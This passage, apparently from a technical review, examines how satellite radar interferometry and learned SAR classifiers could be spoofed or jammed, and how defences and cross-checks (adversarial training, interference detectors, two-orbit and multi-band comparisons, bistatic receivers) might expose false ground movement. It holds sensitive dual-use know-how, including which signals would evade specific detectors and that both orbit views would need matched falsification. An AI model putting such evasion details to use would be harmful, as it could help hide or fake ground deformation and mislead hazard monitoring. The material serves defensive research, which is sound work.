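To fool the classifier, an attacker has to choose j₁ so that the pixel is suitably bright. The phase of j₁ hardly matters when j₁ is much stronger than the echo. To fake a chosen movement, the attacker must also control the phase difference between j₁ and j₂. If a reflector moves 1 cm towards the radar between two passes, it shifts by a thirtieth of a pixel in an MSTAR image, which would probably not change a classifier's output. At that radar's wavelength of about 3.1 cm, the same movement changes the phase by nearly two thirds of a cycle.

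An arrangement of reflectors that fools a classifier may therefore have little effect on an interferogram. Reflectors left in place would appear as stable points. To imitate movement, someone would have to shift them all between passes, as researchers did with the single reflector in Ostrava.

Even the amplitude results may need correction for phase. Ye and colleagues add the scatterer's brightness to that of the image, but a radar adds the two echoes as vectors, so the result depends on their relative phase. If the echoes are equally strong, the combined brightness can be anything from zero to double that of either one. The simulated pattern is reliable only where the scatterer is much stronger than what it covers.

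Satellites make part of the attacker's task easier. Their orbits are public and repeat-pass interferometry needs almost the same view each time, so the attacker would know the viewing direction, which the SAIPAS attacker does not. But the lower resolution of many satellite images would make the attack harder. A vehicle six metres long spans about 20 pixels in MSTAR but only one or two in these images, so several reflectors on it would merge into a single bright point and could no longer form a pattern in the image.

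Disruption avoids nearly all of these requirements. Unrelated signals are enough to lower the coherence, so the attacker does not need to know the phase of the ground, match one date to the next or study the network. Naturally low coherence already hid the uplift at Nevados de Chillán from the volcano detector. For somebody who only wants to hide movement, noise may therefore be a better choice than an adversarial pattern, as static was in RAND's speech test. Noise has the same drawback as RAND's reflectors, because an operator who checks the coherence map can see that something is wrong at the site.

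## Tests of learned defences

Engineers can protect a learned system by training it to resist altered inputs, by detecting interference before the data reach it, or by removing the interference. Researchers have tried each approach on radar data, but almost always against small digital changes or accidental interference. Short searches found no test of whether a learned defence could detect a deliberately false signal in an interferogram.

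### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training adds an opponent to the ordinary training of a network's parameters θ. For each image, software first looks for the change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the network to reduce the loss on the altered image. In symbols, the aim is to

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with |δ| ≤ ε at every pixel ]

where f_θ is the network with parameters θ. The part in brackets is the attacker's objective from the previous section.

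The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a small random change and repeatedly adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, cutting back any change that exceeds the limit. With ten steps per image, training with this search takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

### Five networks under six attacks

Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the method on five networks in *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models*. The networks ranged in size from A-ConvNet, with 0.39 million parameters, to ResNet101, with 42.5 million. They classified vehicles in the MSTAR dataset and, in a separate test, bulk carriers, container ships and tankers in Sentinel-1 images.

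The team trained each network normally, then retrained it on PGD attacks that changed each pixel by at most one grey level (ε = 1/255). They attacked both versions with six methods, all with full knowledge of the network. The table shows how the normally trained networks performed on MSTAR.

| Attack | How it works | Effect before adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step in the direction that raises the loss | Worst for the two VGG networks |
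| BIM and PGD | Many small steps; PGD starts from a random change | Far more damaging than FGSM to the two ResNets |
| DeepFool and FMN | Search for the smallest change that alters the label | As damaging as PGD to A-ConvNet and the VGGs, slightly less to the ResNets |
| C&W | A slow search that weighs the size of the change against its effect | Less damaging than DeepFool and FMN to A-ConvNet and the VGGs, more to the ResNets |

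The C&W comparison uses a limit on the total size of the change, and the others use the limit on each pixel.

All five networks classified unaltered MSTAR images almost perfectly both before and after adversarial training. Under attacks that could change each pixel by at most one shade, the retrained networks still classified 70 to 90% of images correctly. ResNet18 and A-ConvNet did best, at about 85% across the attacks. When the limit applied to the total change to the image instead, the gains were less even, and BIM and PGD still considerably reduced the ResNets' accuracy.

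The ships were harder to classify, and accuracy on unaltered images was only about 80%. Adversarial training slightly lowered that accuracy for A-ConvNet and the VGGs but raised it for the ResNets. Chen and colleagues suggest that the altered images served as extra training data, which large networks need most. They report that adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than 1% for both datasets, so its main drawback is the computing time it requires.

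The protection is narrow, however. When the team let PGD change each pixel by three shades instead of one, the retrained networks' resistance almost completely failed on MSTAR. All six attacks make small changes to pixels, so resisting the five that the networks had not trained on is little evidence that they would resist other kinds of attack. Chen and colleagues warn that the defence breaks down against unfamiliar threats and that digital changes lack physical meaning.

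They also traced the networks' answers back to the pixels that had influenced them most. The normally trained networks often relied on the background, while the retrained ones relied more on the vehicle or ship. This is an improvement, but if a retrained network depends more on a target's bright points, a reflector that adds a false one might mislead it more easily. It is unclear from the study whether retraining increases this dependence. According to its image analysis, training strengthened the use of strong echoes, but its discussion describes a shift away from isolated bright points towards their overall arrangement. A test with added reflectors would help settle the question.

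### Why a false echo is a different problem

The networks trained on changes of at most one shade, far smaller than those a reflector causes. The reflectors in Ostrava raised the echo by 8 to 14 dB, which multiplies its amplitude by about 2.5 to 5. If image brightness is proportional to amplitude, a ground pixel at shade 40 would rise to between 100 and 200, a change 60 to 160 times the training limit.

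The same mismatch would arise with phase. One shade of grey in the volcano detector's images represents about 1.4 degrees of phase, or 0.11 mm of movement for Sentinel-1. Interference 10 dB below the echo can shift the phase by 18.4 degrees, or 13 shades. Training with a larger limit would cover more of these errors, but the limit cannot grow indefinitely, because a large enough change can make an interferogram of still ground show subsidence.

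The training objective works only if the correct label y stays the same after the input is changed and the network can still infer y. It fails when real subsidence and a false signal produce exactly the same interferogram x, because the network has only one output for x and must give both cases the same answer. No training can separate them unless the input also contains something that differs between them, such as the brightness or the coherence.

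Adversarial training might still help against weaker signals if the opponent altered the radar images instead of the finished interferogram. With s₁ and s₂ as the ground's echoes on two dates and j₁ and j₂ as the added signals, the objective would be to

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f_θ(I(s₁ + j₁, s₂ + j₂)), y), with j₁ and j₂ in J ]

where I is the processing that forms the interferogram and J is the set of signals that a device on the ground could produce. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The choice of J would matter a great deal. When RAND retrained its vehicle detector on images with reflectors, the score recovered, but the reflectors were always in the same place.

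### Looking for interference in quicklooks

A detector is instead meant to warn the operator that an image contains interference. The largest recent contest for such detectors was *ClearSAR*, which ESA's research laboratory Φ-lab ran from 27 February to 13 May 2026. Its first track used Sentinel-1 quicklooks, which are compact colour previews of the radar image. The organisers chose 3,940 of them to reflect realistic conditions and a wide variety of interference. They gave the teams 3,154 images with rectangles drawn around the interference and used the other 786 for testing. Both sets had a balanced mix of regions, artefact sizes and types of interference.

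The contest scored detectors by mean average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector. For each prediction, software divides the area shared by the predicted and true rectangles by the total area they cover. The prediction counts as correct if this ratio exceeds a threshold. Average precision summarises, at that threshold, the share of predictions that are correct as the detector finds more of the real artefacts. The contest averaged the result over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

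This score rewards accurate outlines more than an InSAR analyst might need. A detector that found every artefact with no false alarms, but always had an overlap of 0.72, would pass five of the ten thresholds and score only 0.5. The score also does not directly show how many clean images a detector would flag in routine use, where interference is much rarer.

During the contest, ESA showed teams their scores on half of the test images, and it used the whole test set for the final ranking. The rules allowed a submission every 12 hours, or about 150 per team, so teams could tune their software to images that also counted in the final ranking. The organisers planned to check whether up to ten of the best methods were reproducible. ESA was to announce the final ranking at a conference in Tampere, Finland, in September 2026, but short searches found no published winning scores.

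Even an excellent score would not show that a detector can find spoofing, because it was trained on artefacts that people could see and outline. *RFI Artefacts Detection in Sentinel-1 Level-1 SLC Data* describes these as mostly bright linear features, such as curved stripes or "dense raindrops", sometimes with a slight haze. But a transponder that returns the satellite's own pulse can produce a compact bright point that looks much like a building.

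That point may also disappear in the quicklook preview. If the preview showed Sentinel-1's 250 km-wide strip in 500 pixels, each pixel would be 500 metres across and average about 2,500 full-resolution pixels. The strongest Ostrava reflector would then brighten its preview pixel by only about 1%, assuming the surrounding ground was uniformly bright.

A quicklook also contains no phase, so it would look the same if somebody moved a reflector by a centimetre between passes. A quicklook detector could still help an analyst discard dates with obvious interference before processing a long series. ESA has announced a second track, with a separate dataset, that goes beyond quicklooks.

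### Detectors that read earlier data

Some detectors use data from an earlier processing stage, which preserves more evidence. The *RFI Segmentation Model*, a set of downloadable U-Nets, reads Sentinel-1 data that has been focused only in range. It takes both polarisations as complex numbers, which include the phase, and marks the pixels affected by interference in the final image. But it was trained on labelled examples of interference, so having the phase does not mean it can recognise spoofing.

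Alternatively, a system can learn what normal data look like and flag anything unusual. Klumpp, Bachmann and colleagues compared three such methods in *Analysis and Mitigation of RF Interferences in X-band SAR Data* (2026), using raw data from TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X, the German satellites on which several simulations of false terrain are based. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags samples it can separate from the rest in only a few splits. An autoencoder compresses and rebuilds the data, and a large error in the result suggests an unfamiliar signal. A variational autoencoder represents the compressed data as a range of probable values.

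The plain autoencoder performed best. Klumpp and colleagues then compared it with two conventional methods, one that looks for samples much stronger than their neighbours and one that uses the ratio of signal to interference. They concluded that the autoencoder has strong potential for detecting and reducing interference.

The interference in their study comes from airports, harbours, air surveillance and other satellites. An autoencoder should detect such signals well because they differ from normal echoes. A spoofed echo is made to resemble a normal one, so the autoencoder might reconstruct it accurately and fail to flag it. Testing this would require raw data with a known false echo.

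*RFInject* adds simulated interference, though not yet spoofing signals, to clean Sentinel-1 raw data from 145 products recorded between 2019 and 2025. Each burst has ten different versions of the interference. The dataset keeps the clean echoes and the exact settings of every added signal, so a researcher can recreate the contaminated data and measure precisely what a detector missed or a filter failed to restore.

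RFInject covers steady tones, pulsed radars and transmitters that hop between frequencies, all narrowband. A detector could perform perfectly on these and still miss a copy of the satellite's pulse, which occupies the radar's full bandwidth.

### Repairing raw radar data

Removal goes further than detection and attempts to recover the echoes underneath the interference. In *Detection of Radio Frequency Interference in Raw SAR Data Using U-Net Segmentation*, Hendy, Czerkawski and colleagues (2024) trained a network to outline interference in simulated Sentinel-1 raw data. In *RFI Mitigation on Raw SAR Data Using U-Net for Enhanced Signal Reconstruction*, Hendy, Al-Hourani and colleagues (2025) built a system that repairs the data without a separate detection step.

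The system has two U-Nets, one for the magnitude of each raw sample and one for its phase. Software combines their outputs into a repaired signal and focuses it into an image. For training and testing, the team simulated one-second recordings of 612 cities and made eight contaminated versions of each. The interference was pulses of steadily changing frequency, spread over 10 to 30% of the radar's bandwidth. The final test used 162 cities excluded from training.

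| Measure | With interference | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Error in raw magnitude | 1.413 | 0.033 |
| Same, only where interference was present | 1.545 | 0.028 |
| Error in raw phase | 0.000314 | 0.000096 |
| Same, only where interference was present | 0.000355 | 0.000098 |
| Error in the focused image | 0.00238 | 0.00051 |
| Similarity to the clean image (1 = identical) | 0.783 | 0.909 |

The repair reduced the mean squared error by 98% in magnitude but by only 69% in phase. The software had scaled the phase to run from −1 to 1. If the errors are on that scale, the typical phase error fell from 3.2 to 1.8 degrees.

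Both values are surprisingly small, since under the arrow model even interference 10 dB below the echo causes a typical phase error of about 13 degrees. This is probably because the team shrank each recording from 1,871 by 5,565 samples to 256 by 256, so each remaining value represents about 159 original ones. Raw phase varies almost at random between samples, so averaging brings most values close to zero and makes any difference look small. The method also treats phase as an ordinary number and ignores that it wraps around. The phase figures therefore show an improvement on the reduced data, but not how accurately the system would restore a full recording.

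The tests also do not show what would happen in an interferogram. Hendy and colleagues compared the raw phase and the focused images with clean versions, but did not pair a repaired image with a second image of the same place. Any phase error left in the repaired image would pass directly into the interferogram. The natural next test would be to contaminate one image of a clean pair, repair it, and compare the resulting interferogram's phase and coherence with those of the original.

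After repair, some interference remained but was hard to see, even in heavily contaminated recordings. This is good for someone who wants a readable picture, but it could mislead someone who measures phase, because part of the error would remain without the visible warning. A repaired product should therefore record which samples the software changed, as Sentinel-1's rule-based filter does for each burst.

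### Removal on real images

Results from simulations may not carry over to real satellites. *DIFNet* (2024) presents a network trained on data from MiniSAR, an airborne radar, and tested on a Sentinel-1 image of the Korean region from 16 February 2019. In the simulated test, the network reduced a measure of remaining image error from 0.24 to 0.04, while a notch filter, which blocks the affected frequencies, reduced it to 0.09. On the Sentinel-1 image, the same measure fell from 3.40 to 2.19 with DIFNet and to 2.34 with the notch filter, a proportionally much smaller advantage for the network.

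An older network, PISNet, achieved a higher signal-to-noise ratio than DIFNet on a simulated image (25.05 dB against 23.51 dB), but it did not work at all on the Sentinel-1 data. A good score on one radar is therefore weak evidence that a repair network will work on another.

Removing radio interference can also damage good data. *RFI Removal from SAR Imagery via Sparse Parametric Estimation of LFM Interferences* (2025) compares several methods on Sentinel-1 images that retain their phase, including one of the Baltic coast of northern Sweden. One method removed many bright points even where there was no interference. In an ordinary image this looks like excessive smoothing, but in interferometry those points may be the persistent scatterers that analysts use to measure movement.

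The paper's own method, which uses no trained network, estimates the frequency of each interfering pulse and how fast that frequency changes, then subtracts the strongest pulses one at a time. It kept more fine detail than the other methods. However, fine detail in the image does not show that the phase is accurate, and the subtraction works only for signals that fit the assumed form.

None of these methods is designed to remove a false echo that matches the satellite's pulse. A network that learned to remove such echoes might also remove those from corner reflectors, calibration transponders and the corners of buildings.

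### Letting the system decline to answer

A classifier that must always choose a label will label even inputs unlike anything in its training data. Abstention lets the system decline to answer. The system calculates a score s(x) for how familiar the input is or how certain the classifier is, and answers only if the score exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold prevents more wrong answers but leaves more images for people to check.

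In *A Two-Step Adversarial Sample Detection Technique for SAR Image Classification*, Wang, Zhang and Chen compared adversarial radar images with the originals in the frequency domain, which separates broad shapes from fine detail. They used the differences to build a two-step test for altered images. An operator could withhold the classifier's answer whenever the test finds an alteration. The approach suits attacks that add fine noise, but a smooth false deformation pattern would be harder to detect because it contains little fine detail.

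Chen and colleagues found that when an altered image fooled a network, the map of influential pixels often looked abnormal. An abnormal map is another possible warning sign, but some successful attacks left the map almost unchanged, so checking it would not catch every attack.

Short searches found no tests of abstention on interferograms. One difficulty with abstention is that most unfamiliar data have not been spoofed. On the three volcanic regions left out of training in *Thalia*, the best single-interferogram network raised false alarms for 38% of the interferograms without deformation. A system that abstained on such data would avoid many of these errors, but experts would have to inspect a large share of the images from every new region.

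Abstention could also help an attacker who wants to hide movement. If interference makes the system abstain and nobody follows up, the effect is the same as a missed detection. The operator would need to treat repeated abstentions at one site as a reason to inspect it.

### Learning from a forger

In *SATversary*, Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2025) trained a detector together with the attacker it has to catch, using messages from Iridium, a network of 66 communications satellites. An existing system, SatIQ, recognises the satellites' transmitters by small imperfections in their radio signals, known as fingerprints. If somebody records a genuine message and replays it, their own radio adds different imperfections, which may reveal the replay.

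The team trained two networks against each other. The generator learned to alter messages to hide the imperfections of the attacker's radio, and the discriminator learned to tell these messages from genuine ones. During training, every forged message passed through real radio hardware, and in two of the three set-ups also through a device that imitates the distortions of a wireless link. The generator's changes therefore had to survive physical transmission, unlike most of the attacks on radar images.

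The results are equal error rates, measured at the threshold where the share of forgeries a detector accepts equals the share of genuine messages it rejects. Random guessing would give a rate of 50%.

| Test | SatIQ | New discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay, good reception | 26.4% | – |
| Replay altered by the generator, good reception | 39.8% | – |
| Plain replay through the radios used in training, poor reception | 26.4% | 0.4% |
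| Plain replay through similar radios, poor reception | – | 0.4% |
| Plain replay from a separate dataset with another type of radio | 7.7% | 15.9% |

The generator made forgeries harder for SatIQ to recognise when reception was good, but had almost no effect when reception was poor. The discriminator detected replays almost perfectly when they came through the kind of radio it had trained on. With another kind of radio, it made about twice as many errors as SatIQ. Smailes and colleagues recommend training the discriminator on several kinds of radio before using it in practice.

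The Iridium dataset contains 1.7 million messages from 40 days, or about 42,500 a day. At the best error rate, 0.4%, the discriminator would reject about 170 genuine messages each day, and at 15.9% it would reject nearly 6,800.

The same method could in principle train a detector of false interferograms, with a generator producing false signals and a discriminator trained to detect their traces. Radar would be harder, because a radar pixel mixes the false signal with echoes from the ground, whereas an Iridium receiver gets a message from one transmitter at a time. A false signal from a corner reflector would also lack this kind of fingerprint, because the reflector has no electronics.

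### When the attacker knows the defence

An adaptive attacker knows how a defence works and changes the attack to avoid it. If the operator uses a detector g that raises an alarm above a threshold τ, the attacker's aim becomes

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with g(x + δ) < τ

The change δ must mislead the main system f and stay below the detector's threshold. For an attack from the ground, it must also be a signal that a real device could produce. A defence that catches every existing attack may still fail this test, because those attacks were not designed to evade it.

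| Defence | What an adaptive attacker would change | Did the test include one? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Chen and colleagues | Exceed the training limit, or add an object to the scene | Partly: attacks used full knowledge of the retrained network, and some exceeded the limit |
| Quicklook detector, ClearSAR | Use a signal that leaves no visible artefact | No |
| Autoencoder, Klumpp and colleagues | Make the signal resemble a normal echo | No: the study concerns accidental interference |
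| Repair with U-Nets, Hendy and colleagues | Use a signal unlike the simulated pulses | No |
| Discriminator, Smailes and colleagues | Train a new generator against the finished discriminator | No: the final tests used plain replays |

The last row lacks a test in which an attacker keeps the finished discriminator fixed and searches for its weaknesses, as an attacker could in practice. This gap is easy to overlook because the discriminator was trained against a generator, but the discriminator was still changing during that training.

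Smailes and colleagues show how much an attacker can gain from this kind of search. Their jamming signal, designed specifically to disturb SatIQ's fingerprints, caused a 50% error rate with far less power than ordinary noise needs. SatIQ's resistance to ordinary noise therefore did not show how it would respond to a tailored signal. Similarly, the published detection rate for the conventional constant-phase test does not cover coordinated transmitters.

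A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a given size can cause more than a given share of errors. This is meant to avoid guessing what the attacker will do. Smailes and colleagues cite a demonstration on networks that classify wireless signals. But a certificate for small changes would not cover a reflector that makes a pixel several times brighter.

An attacker may be able to rehearse without inside access, because anyone can download the *RFI Segmentation Model* or train a similar detector on the ClearSAR images. A fair test of an InSAR defence should therefore assume that the attacker has a good copy of it. RFInject adds known signals to clean raw data, which would suit such a test if researchers extended the method to pairs of images and to echoes that match the radar's pulse. They could then let the attacker adjust the signal after each result and measure how much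 false movement goes undetected at a fixed rate of false alarms.

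## Checks against independent measurements

A second measurement can distinguish real subsidence from a false signal that produces the same interferogram, as long as the same false signal or error does not affect both measurements. For example, a transponder that responds to Sentinel-1 on its northbound passes may not affect the southbound passes, a radar with another wavelength or a nearby navigation receiver.

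### Why three images cannot check one another

The cheapest check needs no extra data. It tests whether the closure phase, the sum of the phases around a loop of three interferograms, is zero. For one pixel with complex values z₁, z₂ and z₃,

(z₁z₂*)(z₂z₃*)(z₃z₁*) = |z₁|² |z₂|² |z₃|²

Each value is multiplied by its own complex conjugate, so the result is a positive real number with zero phase. An attacker could replace the entire second image and the loop would still close.

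Averaging changes this, because an average of products is not the product of the averages. *A Conditional Reference for Sentinel-1 Interferometric Closure Over Wheat Fields* (Singh, 2026) gives an example in which the ground is steady but the echo from the crop canopy above it changes between dates. The averaged interferograms have phases of −13.4, −40.9 and +29.1 degrees. Their closure phase, calculated from the unrounded values, is −25.3 degrees, whereas the ground alone would give zero.

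A false signal that shares an averaging window with the ground would act like the canopy. If it has half the ground's power and phases of 0, 60 and 140 degrees on the three dates, the closure phase is about −16 degrees. With the same phases but ten times the ground's power, the closure phase is only about 6 degrees, because the false signal dominates. For a false trend of 1 cm a year, sampled every six days, the closure phase is less than a thousandth of a degree. A closure check might therefore reveal a weak, erratic false signal but would miss a strong or slow one.

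The closure check is better at finding processing errors. A one-cycle unwrapping error in one Sentinel-1 interferogram leaves a closure error of 2.77 cm around the loop. *Multi-Track Time-Series Burst-Overlap Interferometry for Resolving Horizontal Deformation in Earthquake-Cycle Studies* (2026) uses closure to remove a velocity bias caused by averaging. For each interferogram, the software averages the closure phases of all the loops that contain it. The interferogram's bias is present in every one of these loops, while the other contributions vary, so the average estimates the bias.

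Natural changes also prevent loops from closing. ESA's *FRINGE 2026* (2026), the programme of a radar interferometry conference, lists several talks that connect closure phase with soil moisture and vegetation. On small sites, chance can also produce what looks like a closure signal. Singh tested wheat fields near Varanasi in India for a closure signal shared by different parts of a field. Of 112 tests, 15 passed the usual threshold for significance, compared with about six expected by chance. But simulations with no real agreement between dates produced at least 15 significant results in 1.5% of runs if neighbouring pixels were moderately correlated, and in 72.5% if they were strongly correlated. One field with only three usable pixels had a closure phase of +54.3 degrees in one polarisation and −51.7 degrees in the other.

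### Two orbits and a supposed 10 mm of subsidence

A second viewing direction adds information that the first lacks. Brouwer and Hanssen (2024), in *Estimating three-dimensional displacements with InSAR*, write the movement towards the satellite as

d = e sin θ sin α + n sin θ cos α + u cos θ

where e, n and u are the movements east, north and up, θ is the viewing angle from the vertical, and α is the compass direction from the ground to the satellite.

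Suppose a map shows that the ground has sunk 10 mm straight down. A northbound pass viewing the ground at 30 degrees from vertical should measure 10 × cos 30° = 8.7 mm of movement away from the satellite, and a southbound pass at 40 degrees should measure 7.7 mm. If the ground has not moved and someone has falsified only the northbound measurement, the southbound pass will show no movement, a mismatch of 7.7 mm.

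If each view has an error of 1.5 mm, which is typical of the reflector and transponder experiments, the mismatch has a standard error of about 2 mm. An alarm set at three standard errors would detect this spoof about 80% of the time. It would also flag about 0.27% of unspoofed points, or 2,700 in a map of one million, even if the errors were random.

The table treats the satellite as due west of the site on northbound passes and due east on southbound ones.

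| Case | Northbound, away from satellite | Southbound, away from satellite | Calculated movement, assuming none north or south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real subsidence of 10 mm | 8.7 mm | 7.7 mm | 10 mm down |
| Stable ground, northbound view falsified | 8.7 mm | 0 | 5.9 mm down, 7.1 mm east |
| Stable ground, southbound view falsified | 0 | 7.7 mm | 4.1 mm down, 7.1 mm west |
| Real subsidence, hidden in the northbound view | 0 | 7.7 mm | 4.1 mm down, 7.1 mm west |
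| Stable ground, both views falsified to match | 8.7 mm | 7.7 mm | 10 mm down |

A mismatch between two views does not show which one is wrong, because a false movement in one can produce the same numbers as a real movement hidden in the other. Real sideways movement could also explain the mismatch. To narrow the possibilities, Brouwer and Hanssen use knowledge of the site to find a direction in which no movement should occur, such as along the contours of a slope.

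The same reasoning suggests a stronger test for a wide area, based on the direction of horizontal motion. Ground around a subsidence bowl moves towards the centre as it sinks, so the west side moves east and the east side moves west. A false bowl in the northbound view alone would appear to move east on both sides.

NISAR provides two further views because it looks to the left of its path, while Sentinel-1 looks to the right. Rosen (2026), in *NASA ISRO Synthetic Aperture Radar Mission*, shows all four views of a landslide at Palos Verdes, California, in December 2025, combined into movement east, north and up. Four measurements of three unknowns leave one to spare. If the orbits are parallel and all four views equally steep, real movement satisfies

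S(northbound) − S(southbound) + N(northbound) − N(southbound) = 0

where S is Sentinel-1's measurement and N is NISAR's. A false 10 mm in any one view leaves a remainder of 10 mm. If an attacker adds the same false movement to both Sentinel-1 views, the remainder is zero, but the result looks odd in another way. With orbits tilted 12 degrees from north and views at 40 degrees, 10 mm of false sinking would come out as 5 mm of sinking and nearly 3 cm of northward movement.

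### Another wavelength

Real movement changes the path length by the same amount for every radar with the same view, so the phase change depends on the wavelength. Ten millimetres of movement along the line of sight changes the phase by 130 degrees for Sentinel-1, 30 degrees for NISAR and 232 degrees for an X-band radar at 3.1 cm. A transponder built for one band would not normally affect the others, just as X-band satellites were apparently unaffected by the interference over Sevastopol.

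A passive reflector works in every band, but not equally well. The echo from a triangular corner reflector of a given size is inversely proportional to the square of the wavelength, so it is nearly 19 times weaker for NISAR than for Sentinel-1. The same reflector could dominate a Sentinel-1 pixel but contribute little to a NISAR pixel. But the corners of buildings also look different at different wavelengths, so a point that appears in only one band is not necessarily suspicious.

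Measurements from two radars can differ by as much as the spoof in the example even when neither has been spoofed. Zebker and Rosen, in *Phenomenological Comparison of NISAR and Sentinel-1*, found an apparent displacement of −1.3 ± 0.2 cm in NISAR data near Las Vegas, where Sentinel-1 showed little. They suspect that NISAR's longer waves penetrate the soil, so changes in moisture alter the phase.

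At Kilauea in Hawaii, by contrast, NISAR recorded strong deformation that Sentinel-1 missed because its coherence was too low. Ground station measurements supported NISAR, with root-mean-square differences at 14 sites of 7 to 19 mm on northbound passes and 12 to 32 mm on southbound ones. Choosing the radar that showed less movement, which would have worked near Las Vegas, would therefore have given the wrong result at Kilauea.

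Vegetation and the ionosphere limit the comparison further. *Coherence Analysis and Displacement Time Series in Cascadia Constrained by L-band NISAR* (Zebker and Sandwell, 2026) reports a mean coherence over 24 days of 0.41 for NISAR and 0.22 for Sentinel-1 in the Pacific Northwest. Over 72 days the values fell to 0.17 and 0.14, too low for a reliable comparison in most places. Even after ionospheric correction, the noise in NISAR's interferograms averaged 3.7 cm. Zebker and Sandwell estimate that measuring movement to within 2 mm a year will take four to five years of data, but NASA planned three years of science operations, according to Rosen. NISAR could therefore expose a large false jump long before it could rule out a slow false trend.

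### Navigation stations on the ground

A permanent satellite navigation station measures movement in all three directions without using the radar's signal. *Near-Real-Time InSAR Phase Estimation for Large-Scale Surface Displacement Monitoring* describes how NASA's OPERA project uses such stations to check its map of ground movement across North America. Software compares the relative velocity of two stations up to 50 km apart with the radar's measurement of that velocity. An area passes if about 68% of the differences are below 5 mm a year.

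All eight areas tested this way passed. Four others, in Alaska, Florida and Oklahoma, had too few stations for the test. A separate comparison at Kilauea used displacements from July 2016 to December 2024, which includes the 2018 eruption. The root-mean-square differences were 0.9 to 3.4 cm at five stations and 9.4 cm at a sixth, the closest to the crater that collapsed.

These results show that the map is accurate near the stations, but they provide little evidence about whether a single point several kilometres from the nearest station is false. The test also compares velocities over years, so it is better suited to checking an archive than a new alert.

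Some products are not fully independent of the stations. The European Ground Motion Service calibrates its maps with a model of navigation measurements, according to *European Ground Motion Service Validation*. If an analyst checks a calibrated map against the same stations, part of the agreement comes from the calibration. The European Environment Agency also publishes a basic product with separate line-of-sight velocities for northbound and southbound orbits. This product is a better starting point for the cross-orbit check. The agency updates the products only once a year.

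A station can also move with the false target, as the navigation receiver in Ostrava did when it rose with the corner reflector.

### A second receiver for the same pulse

In bistatic radar, one satellite transmits and another receives. A second receiver can test where an echo came from. Suppose a transponder at J delays its reply so that the transmitting satellite sees a false point at P. At the second receiver, the false echo's path differs from the path expected for P by

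[R₁(P) − R₁(J)] − [R₂(P) − R₂(J)]

where R₁ and R₂ are distances to the two satellites. The false point therefore shifts between the two images, as in the simulations by Wu and colleagues, unless the transponder stands at the place it is imitating.

ESA's planned Harmony mission would provide this second view. *Potential of the Bi-Static SAR Satellite Companion Mission Harmony for Land-Ice Observations* describes two receive-only satellites that will pick up Sentinel-1's pulses. In one formation, they will fly about 350 km ahead of it or behind it. In *Harmony mission*, López-Dekker and Rommen state a goal of measuring three-dimensional deformation to 1 mm a year. They list a critical design review in 2027 and a launch in 2029.

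Harmony would be a weak check on false vertical movement at a single point. A Harmony receiver 350 km along the track from Sentinel-1 would measure 10 mm of real subsidence as about 7.9 mm along the combined path, while Sentinel-1 would measure 8.2 mm at 35 degrees. A transponder imitating that subsidence by shifting its phase would add the same 8.2 mm to both measurements. Harmony's measurements of real and false subsidence would differ by about 0.3 mm, which is less than the usual measurement error. Movement along the flight direction would differ much more between the receivers.

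A corner reflector sends its echo back towards the transmitter, so it should look dim to a receiver more than 20 degrees away. Building corners do the same, so interpreting this clue also requires a record of what stands on the site.

A smaller test might come sooner. ESA's *Time to say goodbye to Sentinel-1A* (2026) reports that the satellite stopped routine work on 29 June 2026. Miranda and colleagues said that month that it would enter a bistatic configuration with Sentinel-1C during its disposal, planned for the end of the year. ESA might collect data then and would release them if they proved useful. The data would be directly relevant to spoofing if a calibration transponder were in view.

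### Finding the transmitter

When two measurements disagree, an operator can look for a transmitter near the site. Ground networks of navigation receivers can locate jammers, but *Space-Based GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Detection Evaluation Through Multi-Satellite Data Integration* (2026) notes that they are costly in remote regions and often can't be used in conflict zones for political reasons. Satellites can monitor these areas without either problem.

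Gorman's study of the GPS jammer near Shiraz, reported in GPS World, compared NISAR with CYGNSS, eight small NASA satellites that measure GPS signals reflected from the Earth. The jammer raised the noise in those reflections. Gorman fitted a model in which the interference weakens with the square of the distance.

| Method | Detections used | Distance from the jammer's known position |
|---|---|---|
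| CYGNSS, average position of all detections | 785 | 32.1 km |
| CYGNSS, inverse-square fit | 785 | 4.33 km |
| NISAR, crossing of two bearings | 17 | 6.26 km |
| Both combined | – | 4.69 km |

The CYGNSS software detected nothing on two dates when the jammer was off, which is good evidence that the detections came from the jammer. But Gorman searched only within 200 km of a known position, and one jammer is too few to rank the two systems. Both NISAR passes followed the same track, so their bearings crossed at only 8.1 degrees. Gorman estimates that a southbound pass could reduce the error to less than 2 km, but none was available.

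Neither CYGNSS nor the streaks in NISAR images would be likely to reveal a transponder that imitates Sentinel-1's echoes. CYGNSS measures GPS frequencies, which Sentinel-1 does not use. The streaks appear in NISAR images because a jammer's noise does not match the radar pulse and smears across the image, whereas a returned copy of the pulse focuses to a point.

Two radar receivers can locate a source of interference better than one. The difference in the signal's arrival time at the two receivers places the source on a curve, and a second measurement gives another curve that crosses the first. If the satellites' positions hardly change between measurements, the curves nearly coincide and the crossing point is uncertain. *Geometry-Enhanced Interference Localization in Bistatic SAR via Virtual Baseline Construction* (2026) pairs pulses recorded at different times to improve the geometry. On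 measured data, this reduced the location error from 20 km to tens of metres.

*An Intersection Localization Method for RFI in Multi-Channel SAR* (2025) uses two channels of one radar instead. The method narrowed the transmitter's possible positions to a single cluster, but the interference was simulated and added to real data. When signals from several transmitters overlap, software has to separate them first. *Phase-Aligned Discrimination of Multi-Source RFI in Dual-Polarization SAR* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) does this on real Sentinel-1 data using the phase difference between the two polarisations, which varies from source to source. All three methods were developed for ordinary interference, which is easier to distinguish from echoes than a copied pulse is.

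### Adding the checks to a learned system

The simplest design gives the network both measurements as inputs. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (2025), a model for mapping the Earth's surface, already takes Sentinel-1 images from both orbit directions. Its developers also blanked out random lines in the training images so that the model would cope with gaps. But it uses brightness without phase, and they did not train it to detect deception. Ordinary training data would contain few examples in which one view is false, and a network trained only on such data might learn to rely on the clearer view. It would need training examples with a false signal in each view alone and in both.

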